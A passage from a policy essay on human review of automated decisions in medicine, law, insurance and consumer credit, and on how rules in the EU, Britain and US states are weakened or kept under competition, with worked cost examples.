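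If the doctors found no mistakes in 250 reviews, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 bad renewals in every 1,000. Before the trial, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But those patients had new complaints, and the main danger in a renewal is that the software repeats a prescription that was right a year ago but no longer is, for example because the patient's kidneys have begun to fail.

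The trial also exempts one company from a minimum requirement that still applies to its competitors. An online clinic without the exemption must pay a doctor to approve each renewal, and will struggle to match a price of $4. If that clinic asks Utah for the same exemption, the state will find it hard to refuse. Exemptions meant as experiments can therefore spread among competitors, just as lenders dismiss their clerks when rivals do.

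### What a lawyer promises by signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, that her factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them, and that her legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. If the certification is false, a judge can fine her and normally holds her firm responsible too.

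In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion also says that a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time she actually spends, including time spent checking the AI's work. Drafting with AI therefore reduces her bill, but she is still paid for careful review. A lawyer who charges a fixed fee earns nothing extra for review, so competition is more likely to make her do less of it.

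The English High Court explained the same duty in *Ayinde*, a June 2025 judgment on two cases. In one, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homelessness claim against a London council. In the other, 18 of 45 citations were to nonexistent cases, and the solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face costs orders, contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not worked.

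California's SB 574, which the governor signed on the same day as AB 1979, bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). They must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors, and must tell the court when they have used it for a document they file. A responsible lawyer must have "personally verified" every citation in a filing.

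Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* shows that an earlier wording was "personally read and verified". The difference matters because a lawyer can verify in seconds that a case exists, but she has to read it to know whether it supports her argument.

California's courts also give a lawyer a generous 21 days to withdraw or correct a faulty filing before they impose sanctions under the signature rule, even when the judge rather than the opponent raised the problem. A careless lawyer may therefore have little to fear from this rule the first time, much like Colorado's employers, who have 60 days to cure a violation. Other courts can still penalize her under their own rules, and the State Bar can discipline her.

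### Who finds the invented cases

In 2023, courts began to punish lawyers over cases that AI had invented. A New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a claim against the airline Avianca, whose own lawyers had been unable to find the cases their opponents cited. One of the fined lawyers said he had not realised ChatGPT could make up cases, so the threat of a fine could not have made him check for invented ones.

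That excuse is now less credible, but the problem has grown. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such inventions held several hundred cases. Many involved people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Attorneys, arbitrators, judicial officers, and alternative resolution providers* (2026) still described a "steady stream" of cases in which lawyers and judges had carelessly relied on AI.

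Fines have risen too. In 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000, and a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false.

A $10,000 fine should be enough to make checking citations worthwhile. If a brief cites 20 cases and a lawyer needs five minutes to look up each one, checking them all costs $500 at $300 an hour. That is worth it if she thinks she has more than a 5% chance of being caught if she doesn't check. The real chance is probably much higher, because opposing lawyers and judges usually look up at least the main cases.

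Lawyers who skip the check may trust the software too much or underestimate the chance of getting caught. Perhaps nearly every lawyer does check. The database counts failures, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many filings involved AI.

Opponents are not always reliable either. In the appeal with 21 false quotations, the court found the problem itself and refused to award the other side its legal fees because that side had not reported the fabrications.

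### Automated law firms and human judges

Regulators have allowed some legal work to run almost entirely on AI as long as a named lawyer is responsible for it. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The firm can send a first reminder letter for £2 and take a claim as far as a trial in the small claims court. The client must approve each step, and the software is not allowed to propose case law, where AI is most likely to make things up. The firm's solicitors are responsible for everything the software produces, but they planned to move from checking every document to checking a sample.

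At £2 a letter, a solicitor could not afford to read each one closely. The regulator therefore let the firm check only a sample of letters, but kept the solicitor liable and barred the automated system from the riskiest task. Other debt-recovery firms will have to match the price, and they can do so lawfully only if the regulator lets them check samples too.

Lawmakers have been less willing to let AI decide disputes. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. California's SB 574 bars arbitrators, the private judges parties hire to settle disputes, from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. California regulates public judges less directly. A rule of court requires the state's courts to set their own policies on AI use, as Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s SB 574* explains, and SB 574 directs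 the state's Judicial Council to revisit its standard on the subject.

Judges, like other professionals, can sign work they haven't properly reviewed. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained false quotations and other mistakes after lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors. Both judges later said that members of their staff had used AI. At least one party in every case has a strong reason to read the ruling closely, even though judges have no opponent of their own.

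### Liability, detection, or both

A patient is much less likely to expose a bad refusal than a lawyer is to expose a false citation. Patients often can't tell whether the insurer was entitled to refuse, and a bill of a few hundred dollars may not seem worth a fight. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports an even lower national figure from SB 1120's author, that fewer than 0.2% of the 49 million claims refused in 2021 were appealed.

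Appeals often succeed. Federal inspectors found in 2018 that private Medicare plans reversed 75% of appealed refusals, according to the letter from Rep. DelBene's office. A 2026 report put the figure at 95% for care after a hospital stay. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so these rates overstate the share of all refusals that are wrong.

Patients may also need to persist. ProPublica describes the case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose insurer, Cigna, refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records had not shown a deficiency before the test. He won only when the case went to an independent reviewer, seven months after the test.

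Even then, Cigna paid only the bill it had owed all along. If that is the worst outcome, an insurer loses nothing by first denying the claim.

Suppose software flags 1,000 claims of $350 each for refusal, and 100 of them deserve payment. A proper review costs $30 a claim, so an insurer that reviews them all spends $30,000 on review and pays out $35,000. An insurer that signs the whole batch of refusals spends almost nothing on review and pays only the wrongly refused patients who appeal. The table shows the penalty per exposed mistake at which the two approaches would cost the same, ignoring the cost of handling appeals.

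| Share of wrongful refusals exposed | Claims paid after appeal | Saving from signing unread | Penalty per exposed mistake that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,750 | $63,250 | $12,650 |
| 20% | $7,000 | $58,000 | $2,900 |
| 50% | $17,500 | $47,500 | $950 |
| 100% | $35,000 | $30,000 | $300 |

Making detection 20 times as likely cuts the necessary penalty by a factor of 42, because each detected mistake also forces the insurer to pay the claim. So if doubling the detection rate costs the same as doubling the penalty, a regulator should double the detection rate. But some penalty is needed even if every mistake is detected. Otherwise the insurer can save the cost of its doctors by leaving patients to find the mistakes.

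The comparison between Cigna's doctors and lawyers in court fits this reasoning, but the two groups also differ in how much they sign. The director with 121,000 refusals signed about 2,000 a day, counting weekends, while a lawyer may sign a few filings a week. Volume alone could explain why lawyers read what they sign and Cigna's doctors do not.

The Los Angeles debt cases that Worledge and colleagues audited come closer. The lawyers in those cases work under the same signature rule as other California lawyers, but they had no opponent because the defendants never responded. Some of the claims that won should have failed outright, which suggests that a lawyer's liability does little when nobody on the other side reads her work. But debt buyers also file claims in bulk, which could also explain the bad claims, and the auditors did not check contested cases for comparison.

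Medicare could run a better test with WISeR. It could have independent doctors check a random 2% of refusals by one group of clinicians and 20% of those by another, and double the usual penalty for each mistake for half of each group. If clinicians read more carefully when more of their refusals were checked, but not when the penalty was larger, then the chance of being caught would be what keeps their review careful. Checking 20% of 10,000 refusals, at 12 minutes each, would take 400 hours of a doctor's time, a modest cost of $60,000 at the rate used above.

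## Whether review on request is enough: credit decisions

Few patients appeal when an insurer refuses a claim, so the insurer can save money by not having a person review its refusals. Consumer lenders have a similar incentive, and they automated much earlier. The American firm Fair, Isaac sold its first credit scoring system in 1958. Today, European and American laws mostly let a lender's software refuse applicants on its own and help those applicants only afterwards. Europeans can ask for a person to review the decision, while Americans are given the reasons for it.

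### How software decides a loan

An applicant enters her income, rent and job, and the lender adds her record from a credit agency and perhaps her recent bank transactions. After checks for identity and fraud, a model uses the data to calculate a score that estimates how likely she is to stop paying. A cut-off score then determines whether she is approved.

A lender's cut-off for refusing applicants depends on how much it earns when a loan is repaid and how much it loses when one isn't. If a lender earns €60 on a €1,000 loan that is repaid and loses €540 on average when the borrower defaults, it breaks even when 10% of borrowers default, so it refuses anyone whose estimated risk is higher. If it charges enough to earn €120 from each borrower who repays, it can accept a risk of up to about 18%. Many lenders therefore charge riskier applicants a higher rate instead of refusing them, so a mistake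 in the data can raise someone's rate without leading to a refusal.

People still choose the cut-off and the prices. Clerks check documents, follow up fraud alerts, and read applications that fall near the cut-off or involve large sums, such as mortgages. They seldom see applications for small loans that the software clearly refuses. Upstart, an American company whose software assesses borrowers for banks, reported that about nine in ten loans made through it in 2024 needed no human involvement. That figure covers only loans granted, so it doesn't show how many refusals a person saw.

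### The European right to a second look

A lender that promises an answer in seconds can argue that it qualifies for the GDPR's contract exception. If it does, it owes a human review only to customers who ask. Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (*Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) gives applicants a similar right. A lender can't avoid it by having a clerk approve the score.

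The article also requires a lender that refuses an application to tell the applicant without delay and, if software assessed them, to explain how to contest the decision and get a human assessment. A refused borrower should therefore learn from the refusal that software was involved, whereas the packer in California might never learn that it had scored her.

Other parts of Article 18 give a reviewer something to check. Lenders must use relevant information about income, expenses and other finances, verify it where necessary, and keep a record of it. If the software has misread a payslip, the reviewer should therefore be able to find the original. Lenders may not take information from social networks or rely exclusively on credit history.

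But the article sets no deadline for the review and no standard for the reviewer's training, time or authority. It also gives the reviewer a reason to be cautious. A lender may grant credit only if its assessment shows that the borrower is likely to repay. If a reviewer wrongly reverses a refusal, the lender can't later cancel the loan because the assessment was done badly, unless the borrower hid or falsified information. In *Los derechos del consumidor*, a legal analysis of these rights, Guillem Izquierdo doubts that they will do much for consumers.

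The right may not yet work in much of the EU. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and in January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. By 1 October, 16 states, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, had still not reported complete laws, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). The Commission gave them two months, after which it could take them to court and ask for financial penalties.

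Some of the 16 were much closer to adopting the necessary law than others. In February, Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* (2026), a country-by-country tracker, listed France as having adopted all of it, although the Commission later disagreed. The tracker showed no progress in Belgium, but CMS's *New European rules on consumer credit transposed into Belgian law* reports that Belgium adopted its act on 9 July. Spain had not passed its reform by 20 November, when the rules were due to apply, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026).

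The delay matters because one private party generally can't sue another under a directive until a national law puts it into effect. A Spanish applicant whose lender relies partly on software therefore can't yet enforce the new right against the lender. She can still use the GDPR, which applies directly, but only if the decision was solely automated.

### The American duty to give reasons

American federal law doesn't entitle a refused credit applicant to a human reviewer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act normally requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. If it refuses, it must give its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. She can sue a lender that breaks the Act.

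The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a way to correct data. If a lender rejects an applicant because of a credit agency's report, it must name the agency and disclose any credit score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of their record and dispute mistakes in it, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate. But the lender doesn't have to reconsider the application after a correction, so the applicant may have to apply again.

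Machine learning makes the duty to give reasons harder to meet, because a model may combine hundreds of factors. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that reasons must be specific and must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Lenders had been able to tick reasons on a sample form, but the CFPB told them not to rely on the form when its reasons don't fit. For example, if a model marks an applicant down for frequent cash withdrawals, the lender can't give "insufficient income" as the reason.

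In May 2025 the bureau withdrew a number of guidance documents, many of them about this Act, and in January 2026 it withdrew another, according to Steptoe's *CFPB withdraws guidance on immigrant fair lending*. But National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that on 5 May 2026 the bureau issued Circular 2026-03, which holds lenders that use complex algorithms fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons. The duty comes from the Act and its regulation, so lenders would still have to give reasons if the bureau withdrew this circular too.

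| Law | What a refused applicant gets without asking | What she can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, under the contract exception | Information that software makes such decisions, and how | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Notice that software assessed her, and how to contest the result | An explanation, a chance to give her view and a review |
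| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The main reasons, or notice that she can ask for them | The reasons, if the lender has not given them |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | The credit agency's name, and any score the lender used | Her record, and correction of mistakes in it |

Each system lacks something that the other provides. An American applicant may learn that the lender thinks she earns too little, yet have no right to make anyone there consider her proof that it misread her payslip. A European applicant has that right, but she may have to ask for an explanation before she knows what to contest.

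### Why an appeal needs an explanation

In Austria, a woman known in court papers as CK spent years trying to get such an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its method, but the firm objected that the method was a trade secret. A federal court ruled for CK in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing more since the ruling.

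The company's explanation was of little use to her. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score indicating very good credit. Yet its actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Viennese court hearing her case saw clear signs that the information she received was false. An appeal based on that information would have failed, because she would have been arguing against reasons the company had not used.

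That court asked an expert what information CK needed. He listed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He wanted the company to also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

On 27 February 2025, 14 months after deciding the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can contest the decision. A formula or a full account of every step would not be concise or clear enough. The court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people to what extent different data would have changed the result.

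Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her if she earned €1,900 a month instead of €1,700. If she earns €2,100, she can see that the lender has the wrong figure and send a payslip. The lender's scoring formula would have given her more information but made the mistake harder to find.

This kind of explanation is easy to use but hard to verify, which was CK's other problem. The ruling partly addresses this by requiring disputes over trade secrets to go to a regulator or court, which must see the protected material and decide how much to disclose. A company can no longer simply refuse to disclose it, and national law can't impose a blanket exclusion. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

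The EU ruling came more than five years after the federal court ruled for CK, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year. Very few applicants would persist that long, so the right depends heavily on regulators.

German regulators have fined at least two companies for poorly explaining automated credit decisions. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, records that Berlin's authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in May 2023. The bank's software had refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit history and a high income, and he could not get a proper explanation. The Hamburg credit card case was similar. Hamburg's authority reduced that fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked hard to improve its answers to such customers, and the company accepted it.

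The fines give other lenders a reason to improve their explanations too, and customers who understand a refusal can make better use of a review. But the fines give lenders no reason to employ more people to check refusals before issuing them.

### What happens to 100,000 refusals

Suppose lenders refuse 100,000 applications and 1% of those applicants ask for a review. If reviewers reverse 20% of the refusals they review, 200 people get their loans. Now suppose 5% of all the refusals, or 5,000, were wrong, meaning that a careful clerk with the full file would have approved the application. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, 4,800 wrong refusals would stand. If some of the reversals were themselves mistakes, more would stand.

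These figures are illustrative. Cigna's estimate that only 5% of patients would appeal suggests a low request rate is realistic, but borrowers may behave differently, especially if they can get a loan elsewhere within minutes.

The table compares review on request with review of every refusal, using the careful and passive clerks from the earlier comparison of lenders. Each review takes 12 minutes and costs €8.

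| Arrangement | Reviews | Cost | Wrong refusals corrected | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ask, reviewers reverse 20% | 1,000 | €8,000 | 200 | €40 |
| 5% ask, reviewers reverse 20% | 5,000 | €40,000 | 1,000 | €40 |
| 5% ask with better explanations, reviewers reverse 40% | 5,000 | €40,000 | 2,000 | €20 |
| Careful clerks review every refusal | 100,000 | €800,000 | 4,500 | €178 |
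| Passive clerks review every refusal | 100,000 | €800,000 | 450 | €1,778 |

Careful review of every refusal helps far more people than review on request. Compared with the first row, it corrects 4,300 more mistakes for an extra €792,000, or about €184 each. If a wrong refusal costs an applicant €2,000, as assumed earlier, the extra spending is worthwhile. If the clerks are passive, the same sum corrects only 250 more mistakes, at more than €3,100 each. A law that produced token review would do less good than one that persuaded 5% of applicants to appeal.

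Appeals also give reviewers more information, because the applicant can supply a payslip or an explanation that the software never had. But the people who appeal may not be those who need help most. Someone who speaks the language poorly, has little time, or is used to being refused may be less likely to appeal, and software often has less data about such people.

Lenders could learn more about their mistakes by lending to a small random sample of the applicants their software refuses and seeing who repays. Article 18 makes this difficult in the EU because it forbids lending when the assessment indicates that the borrower is unlikely to repay, so European regulators would have to rely more on people carefully reviewing old files.

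### A minimum that leaves automation in place

A right to review on request, like a mere right to object under Article 22, does little to slow the race to full autonomy, because lenders pay only for the reviews that applicants request. At the rates above, review costs 8 cents per refusal if 1% of refused applicants ask for it, compared with €8 if a clerk reads every file. A lender that keeps clerks to read refusals before they go out is therefore at almost as large a disadvantage to fully automated competitors as it would be with no law.

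The right to request a review may cost the lender nothing. If the 200 people whose refusals it reverses all repay, the lender earns €12,000 from them, more than the €8,000 it spent on reviews. Some American card issuers already reconsider refusals by telephone, although no federal law requires it. Having careful clerks read every refusal in advance would bring in €270,000 but cost €800,000. Competition therefore threatens advance review much more than appeals, but the law protects only appeals.

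This low cost makes the minimum easy to maintain, since a rival gains almost nothing by breaking it. A lender might still discourage requests by hiding the link or making people wait on the phone, but regulators should be able to find such obstacles by applying for loans themselves.

The cost would rise sharply if applicants had AI agents that appealed every refusal. Lenders would then have to pay for 100,000 reviews instead of 1,000, the same as under a duty to read every refusal. They would probably want to respond with their own software, and regulators would have to decide how much of a human review software may prepare. Colorado has already decided this for job applicants by barring AI from assisting in the review.

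### Whether borrowers are better off

Defenders of automated credit can accept all this and still argue that stopping the race would make borrowers worse off. Someone whose boiler has broken may prefer an answer tonight to a clerk's review next week. Review also costs about the same for a small loan as for a large one. If a lender earns 6% on what it lends, an €8 review takes 13% of its earnings on a €1,000 loan and 67% on a €200 loan. Lenders would probably charge more for small loans or stop making them.

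The new directive covers many of these small loans, including "buy now, pay later" offers in online shops. It does not require human review of every refusal, yet Austria's Handelsverband still warned that it could bring high bureaucratic costs and fewer ways to pay, while welcoming the protection against excessive debt.

Some evidence from American mortgages supports the defenders. In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2019), Andreas Fuster and colleagues found that technology-based lenders processed applications about 20% faster than others, without more defaults. Robert Bartlett and colleagues, in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2019), found that such lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than other comparable borrowers, but the gap was 40% smaller than at face-to-face lenders. Both studies compare whole companies, and mortgage lenders that rely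 heavily on software still employ people, so neither shows that software does better without a reviewer.

The reply is convincing for small loans when the appeal process is good. It is weaker for mortgages, where even a €100 review, let alone an €8 one, is a tiny part of the price and a wrong refusal can keep a family from having a home. It also fails where applicants can't find out what went wrong, because almost none of them can then use the appeal. Lawmakers could get much of the benefit of both systems by requiring lenders to send specific reasons with every refusal, as American law largely does, and giving applicants the European right to human review.

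They could also make each successful appeal help people who did not appeal. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the software multiplies wages paid every four weeks by 12 instead of 13, which understates yearly income by about 8%. If this fault caused 1,000 of the 5,000 wrong refusals, and 40 of those applicants won their appeals, the lender could correct the software, rerun the old applications and find the other 960 within a day. Article 18 does not require this, although it would cost the lender very little and a rival that refused would gain hardly any advantage.

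## Whether the minimum holds when states and firms compete

Lenders can accept a right to review on request because it costs them little. Stricter rules are more vulnerable to competition, because a government that wants to attract or keep companies can lower the legal minimum for all of them at once. Between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026, lawmakers in Britain, the EU and the United States reopened several of their main rules on human review.

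### Britain gives up the general ban

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. Article 22B keeps a ban, with exceptions, on such decisions when they rely on sensitive data. Article 22C lists the safeguards, including human intervention for those who ask. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, specify by regulation which kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement.

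A British lender that uses no sensitive data no longer needs an exception to automate its refusals. If it did not qualify for one before, its cost of review could fall from €8 to 8 cents per refusal, at the rates used for loans. Under Article 22D, a minister could raise or lower the minimum by ruling on whether a clerk who approves files in seconds counts as human review. Companies would need to persuade far fewer people to get such a ruling than to get a new Act.

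Ministers promised that the whole Act would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. They also had a reason to limit the changes, because companies in the EU can send personal data freely to Britain only while the European Commission considers British protection adequate. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025, after the new articles had become law. The risk of losing it did not prevent this change, though it may limit future ones.

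### The EU's fight over one exception

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to move the EU in a similar direction. Its version of Article 22, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), said that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of the three exceptions applied, and no longer began with a person's right not to be subject to such a decision. A company could also claim that automation was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

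EDRi objected that this would replace a prohibition with a conditional permission. The change to the contract exception matters more for competition, because it would help firms that currently have to employ reviewers.

The Council, where national governments negotiate, first removed the Article 22 amendments from its February text, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The April draft brought them back in a different form. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining that draft, says that several governments had asked for a compromise. The draft kept the prohibition and the wording of the exceptions, but added to the preamble that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), took the same approach.

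| Text | Does the article still ban such decisions in principle? | Can a firm claim that automation is necessary if a clerk could decide? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in force since 2018 | Yes | Uncertain, and some firms do not risk it |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | No, it permits them on conditions | Yes, the article says so |
| Council draft, February 2026 | Yes | Uncertain, as now |
| Council drafts, April and May 2026 | Yes | Yes, the preamble says so |

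Judges use a preamble to interpret the articles, although it creates no duties of its own. The data protection authorities relied on the GDPR's preamble to argue that Article 22 was a ban. If judges give the new sentence similar weight, the prohibition will remain but many more decisions will fall outside it. Barczentewicz, who wants looser rules, fears the opposite. He complains that the Council "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and leaves the meaning to regulators who have read the GDPR too strictly in the past.

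The new sentence would help small employers most, because the regulators' guidelines already favour employers with too many applications to read. Under the Council's spring wording, an employer with only 200 applications could argue that it doesn't matter whether its staff could read them. Small and large employers would compete more evenly, but only because both could reject people without reading their applications. In its preamble, the Commission told companies to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* methods, which leaves human review out of the comparison.

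Governments gave competitiveness as a main reason for the wider package. In March 2026 their leaders called for agreement on all the pending simplification laws by the end of the year, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The same document says that strict digital rules can be "a powerful source of competitive advantage" for firms that follow them. A government can therefore cite competitiveness to defend a rule as well as to weaken one.

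The governments' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but reached agreement two weeks later (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text. Germany had wanted the Commission to study the effects first and disagreed with some of the cookie rules (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

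The mandate is only the Council's opening position. The European Parliament is expected to adopt its own in February 2027, according to Rudl, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that the privacy campaign group noyb rated 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party as weakening privacy. Until the two institutions agree, the version of Article 22 that the Dutch authority enforced against Uber remains the law.

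The same mandate shows how competition can weaken one rule but leave a neighbouring one intact. Noyb objects in *AI* that part of the mandate would let companies use personal data for AI with hardly any limits. White describes that part more mildly, as a clarification that keeps safeguards. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, argues that it would mainly benefit American companies that already hold huge amounts of data. If he is right, European governments would be lowering their own standard and helping their companies' strongest rivals.

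### What a postponement costs the firms that were ready

Lawmakers moved much faster to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The Commission had proposed to link the new start date to when technical standards were completed, with a final deadline in case they were late, but negotiators preferred fixed dates. They reached a deal on 6 May and governments confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

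Without the missing standards and guidance, companies could not be sure what oversight would satisfy the Act. But a delay also puts companies that prepared at a disadvantage. Suppose a warehouse hired two overseers at €60,000 a year each to be ready for August 2026. Keeping them until the duty starts in December 2027 costs €160,000, which a competitor that did not prepare saves. Both firms may conclude that waiting is cheaper and not prepare for the next deadline. If too few firms are ready, governments will have a reason to postpone again.

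EU law became stricter for platform companies in the meantime. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a platform. It has no exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the worker consents to. If it had applied to Uber's temporary suspensions, the company could not have defended them by citing its contract with the drivers.

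Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. They were late with the consumer credit rules, so some drivers may have to wait for the directive's protection. Once national laws are in place, though, the rule will come close to a common minimum, because it covers every platform that organises work in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Regulators also have a limited number of large platforms to watch, and drivers notice when they are suspended.

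### Colorado, California and the federal government

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's 2024 law but worried about its effect on technology companies in the state, and he asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with the present statute, which takes effect in January 2027.

The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms and to assess their systems regularly. The new law relies instead on notice, explanation and review. It keeps the duty to offer human review but changes the limit on that duty. Under the old law, an appeal had to allow for human review if that was technically feasible, which it nearly always is. The new law requires review only as far as is commercially reasonable, so a company can argue that it costs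 too much. But the new law also defines meaningful review, which the old one left open to argument.

A small state has good reason to fear that employers will hire elsewhere. After Colorado began requiring salaries in job advertisements in 2021, some national companies offered remote jobs to people in any state except Colorado. An employer can do the same to escape a rule on software. The threat is weaker in California, which has more than six times as many people as Colorado, and it shrinks as other states pass similar laws.

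California moved in the other direction. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, an earlier version of the ban on dismissing workers by software alone. He objected that it would have forced businesses to send notices about even harmless tools. The veto led to a narrower law, SB 947, which he signed a year later. It puts more weight on the most harmful decisions, such as dismissals, and less on notices about every tool.

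The federal government has tried to stop states from passing such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, and it singled out Colorado's 2024 law.

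Its two reasons were that fifty different sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that American companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win the global race in AI. The first is a fair argument for a uniform rule, which supporters of a common minimum also want. But like the European calls for a level playing field, it doesn't settle how strict that rule should be.

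An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress or the courts can override one, and states have kept regulating since the order. Newsom signed SB 947 more than nine months after it, and Colorado's Attorney General adopted detailed rules in November 2026. But xAI's lawsuit is still holding up enforcement in Colorado, and employers who expect the law to fall may delay hiring reviewers, just as they may after a postponement.

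None of these changes proves that governments lowered their rules because other governments had. They also wanted to cut costs and replace rules that companies found unclear, and might have changed the rules without foreign competition. Lawmakers usually delayed human review, moved it from before the decision to after it, or let companies argue that it costs too much, but rarely abolished it. Each of these changes makes the rule require less, so a company gains less by breaking it.

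### Whether strict rules spread abroad

Competition can also raise standards. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. A company that needs its European customers has to follow EU law when it serves them. If running two versions of its product costs more than using the stricter EU version everywhere, it will follow EU law elsewhere too.

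Human review does not fit this theory well, because a firm can easily provide it in one place and not in another. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications from the EU and 900,000 from other countries. At €8 each, reviewing the EU applications costs €800,000, and reviewing the rest would cost another €7.2 million. If running two separate processes adds €500,000, the lender saves €6.7 million by reviewing only the EU applications.

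A duty to design software in a certain way should spread more easily. Once a provider has built a screen that explains a score and lets a supervisor override it, giving the same screen to customers in Brazil or Texas costs almost nothing. The AI Act's design rules may therefore reach workplaces outside Europe when they start to apply, but they probably will not ensure that supervisors there have time to use the screen.

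Companies' responses to the GDPR support this distinction. In May 2018 Microsoft extended several GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide, naming the rights to see, correct, delete and move their data. Software can do most of the work these rights require. Microsoft did not list a right to human review. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which put them beyond the GDPR's reach. No comparable evidence has emerged of a company that extended human review worldwide because Europe required it for Europeans. Uber's withdrawal of automated suspensions in Europe might have been an example, but the published findings do not cover its practice elsewhere.

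Parliaments have done more than companies to spread human review. Since September 2023, Quebec has required that people be able to present their case to an employee who can review an automated decision. In March 2024, South Korea gave people rights to refuse or question fully automated decisions.

Brazil's 2018 data law, modelled partly on the GDPR, gave people a right to have a person review automated decisions. The following year, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a clause that would have kept the requirement for a human reviewer. He said it would make the business plans of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable and reduce the supply of credit to consumers. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but software may carry it out. Of all the reasons governments have given for loosening these rules, Bolsonaro's comes closest to the claim that human review was too expensive for companies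 to compete.

### The agents these laws leave out

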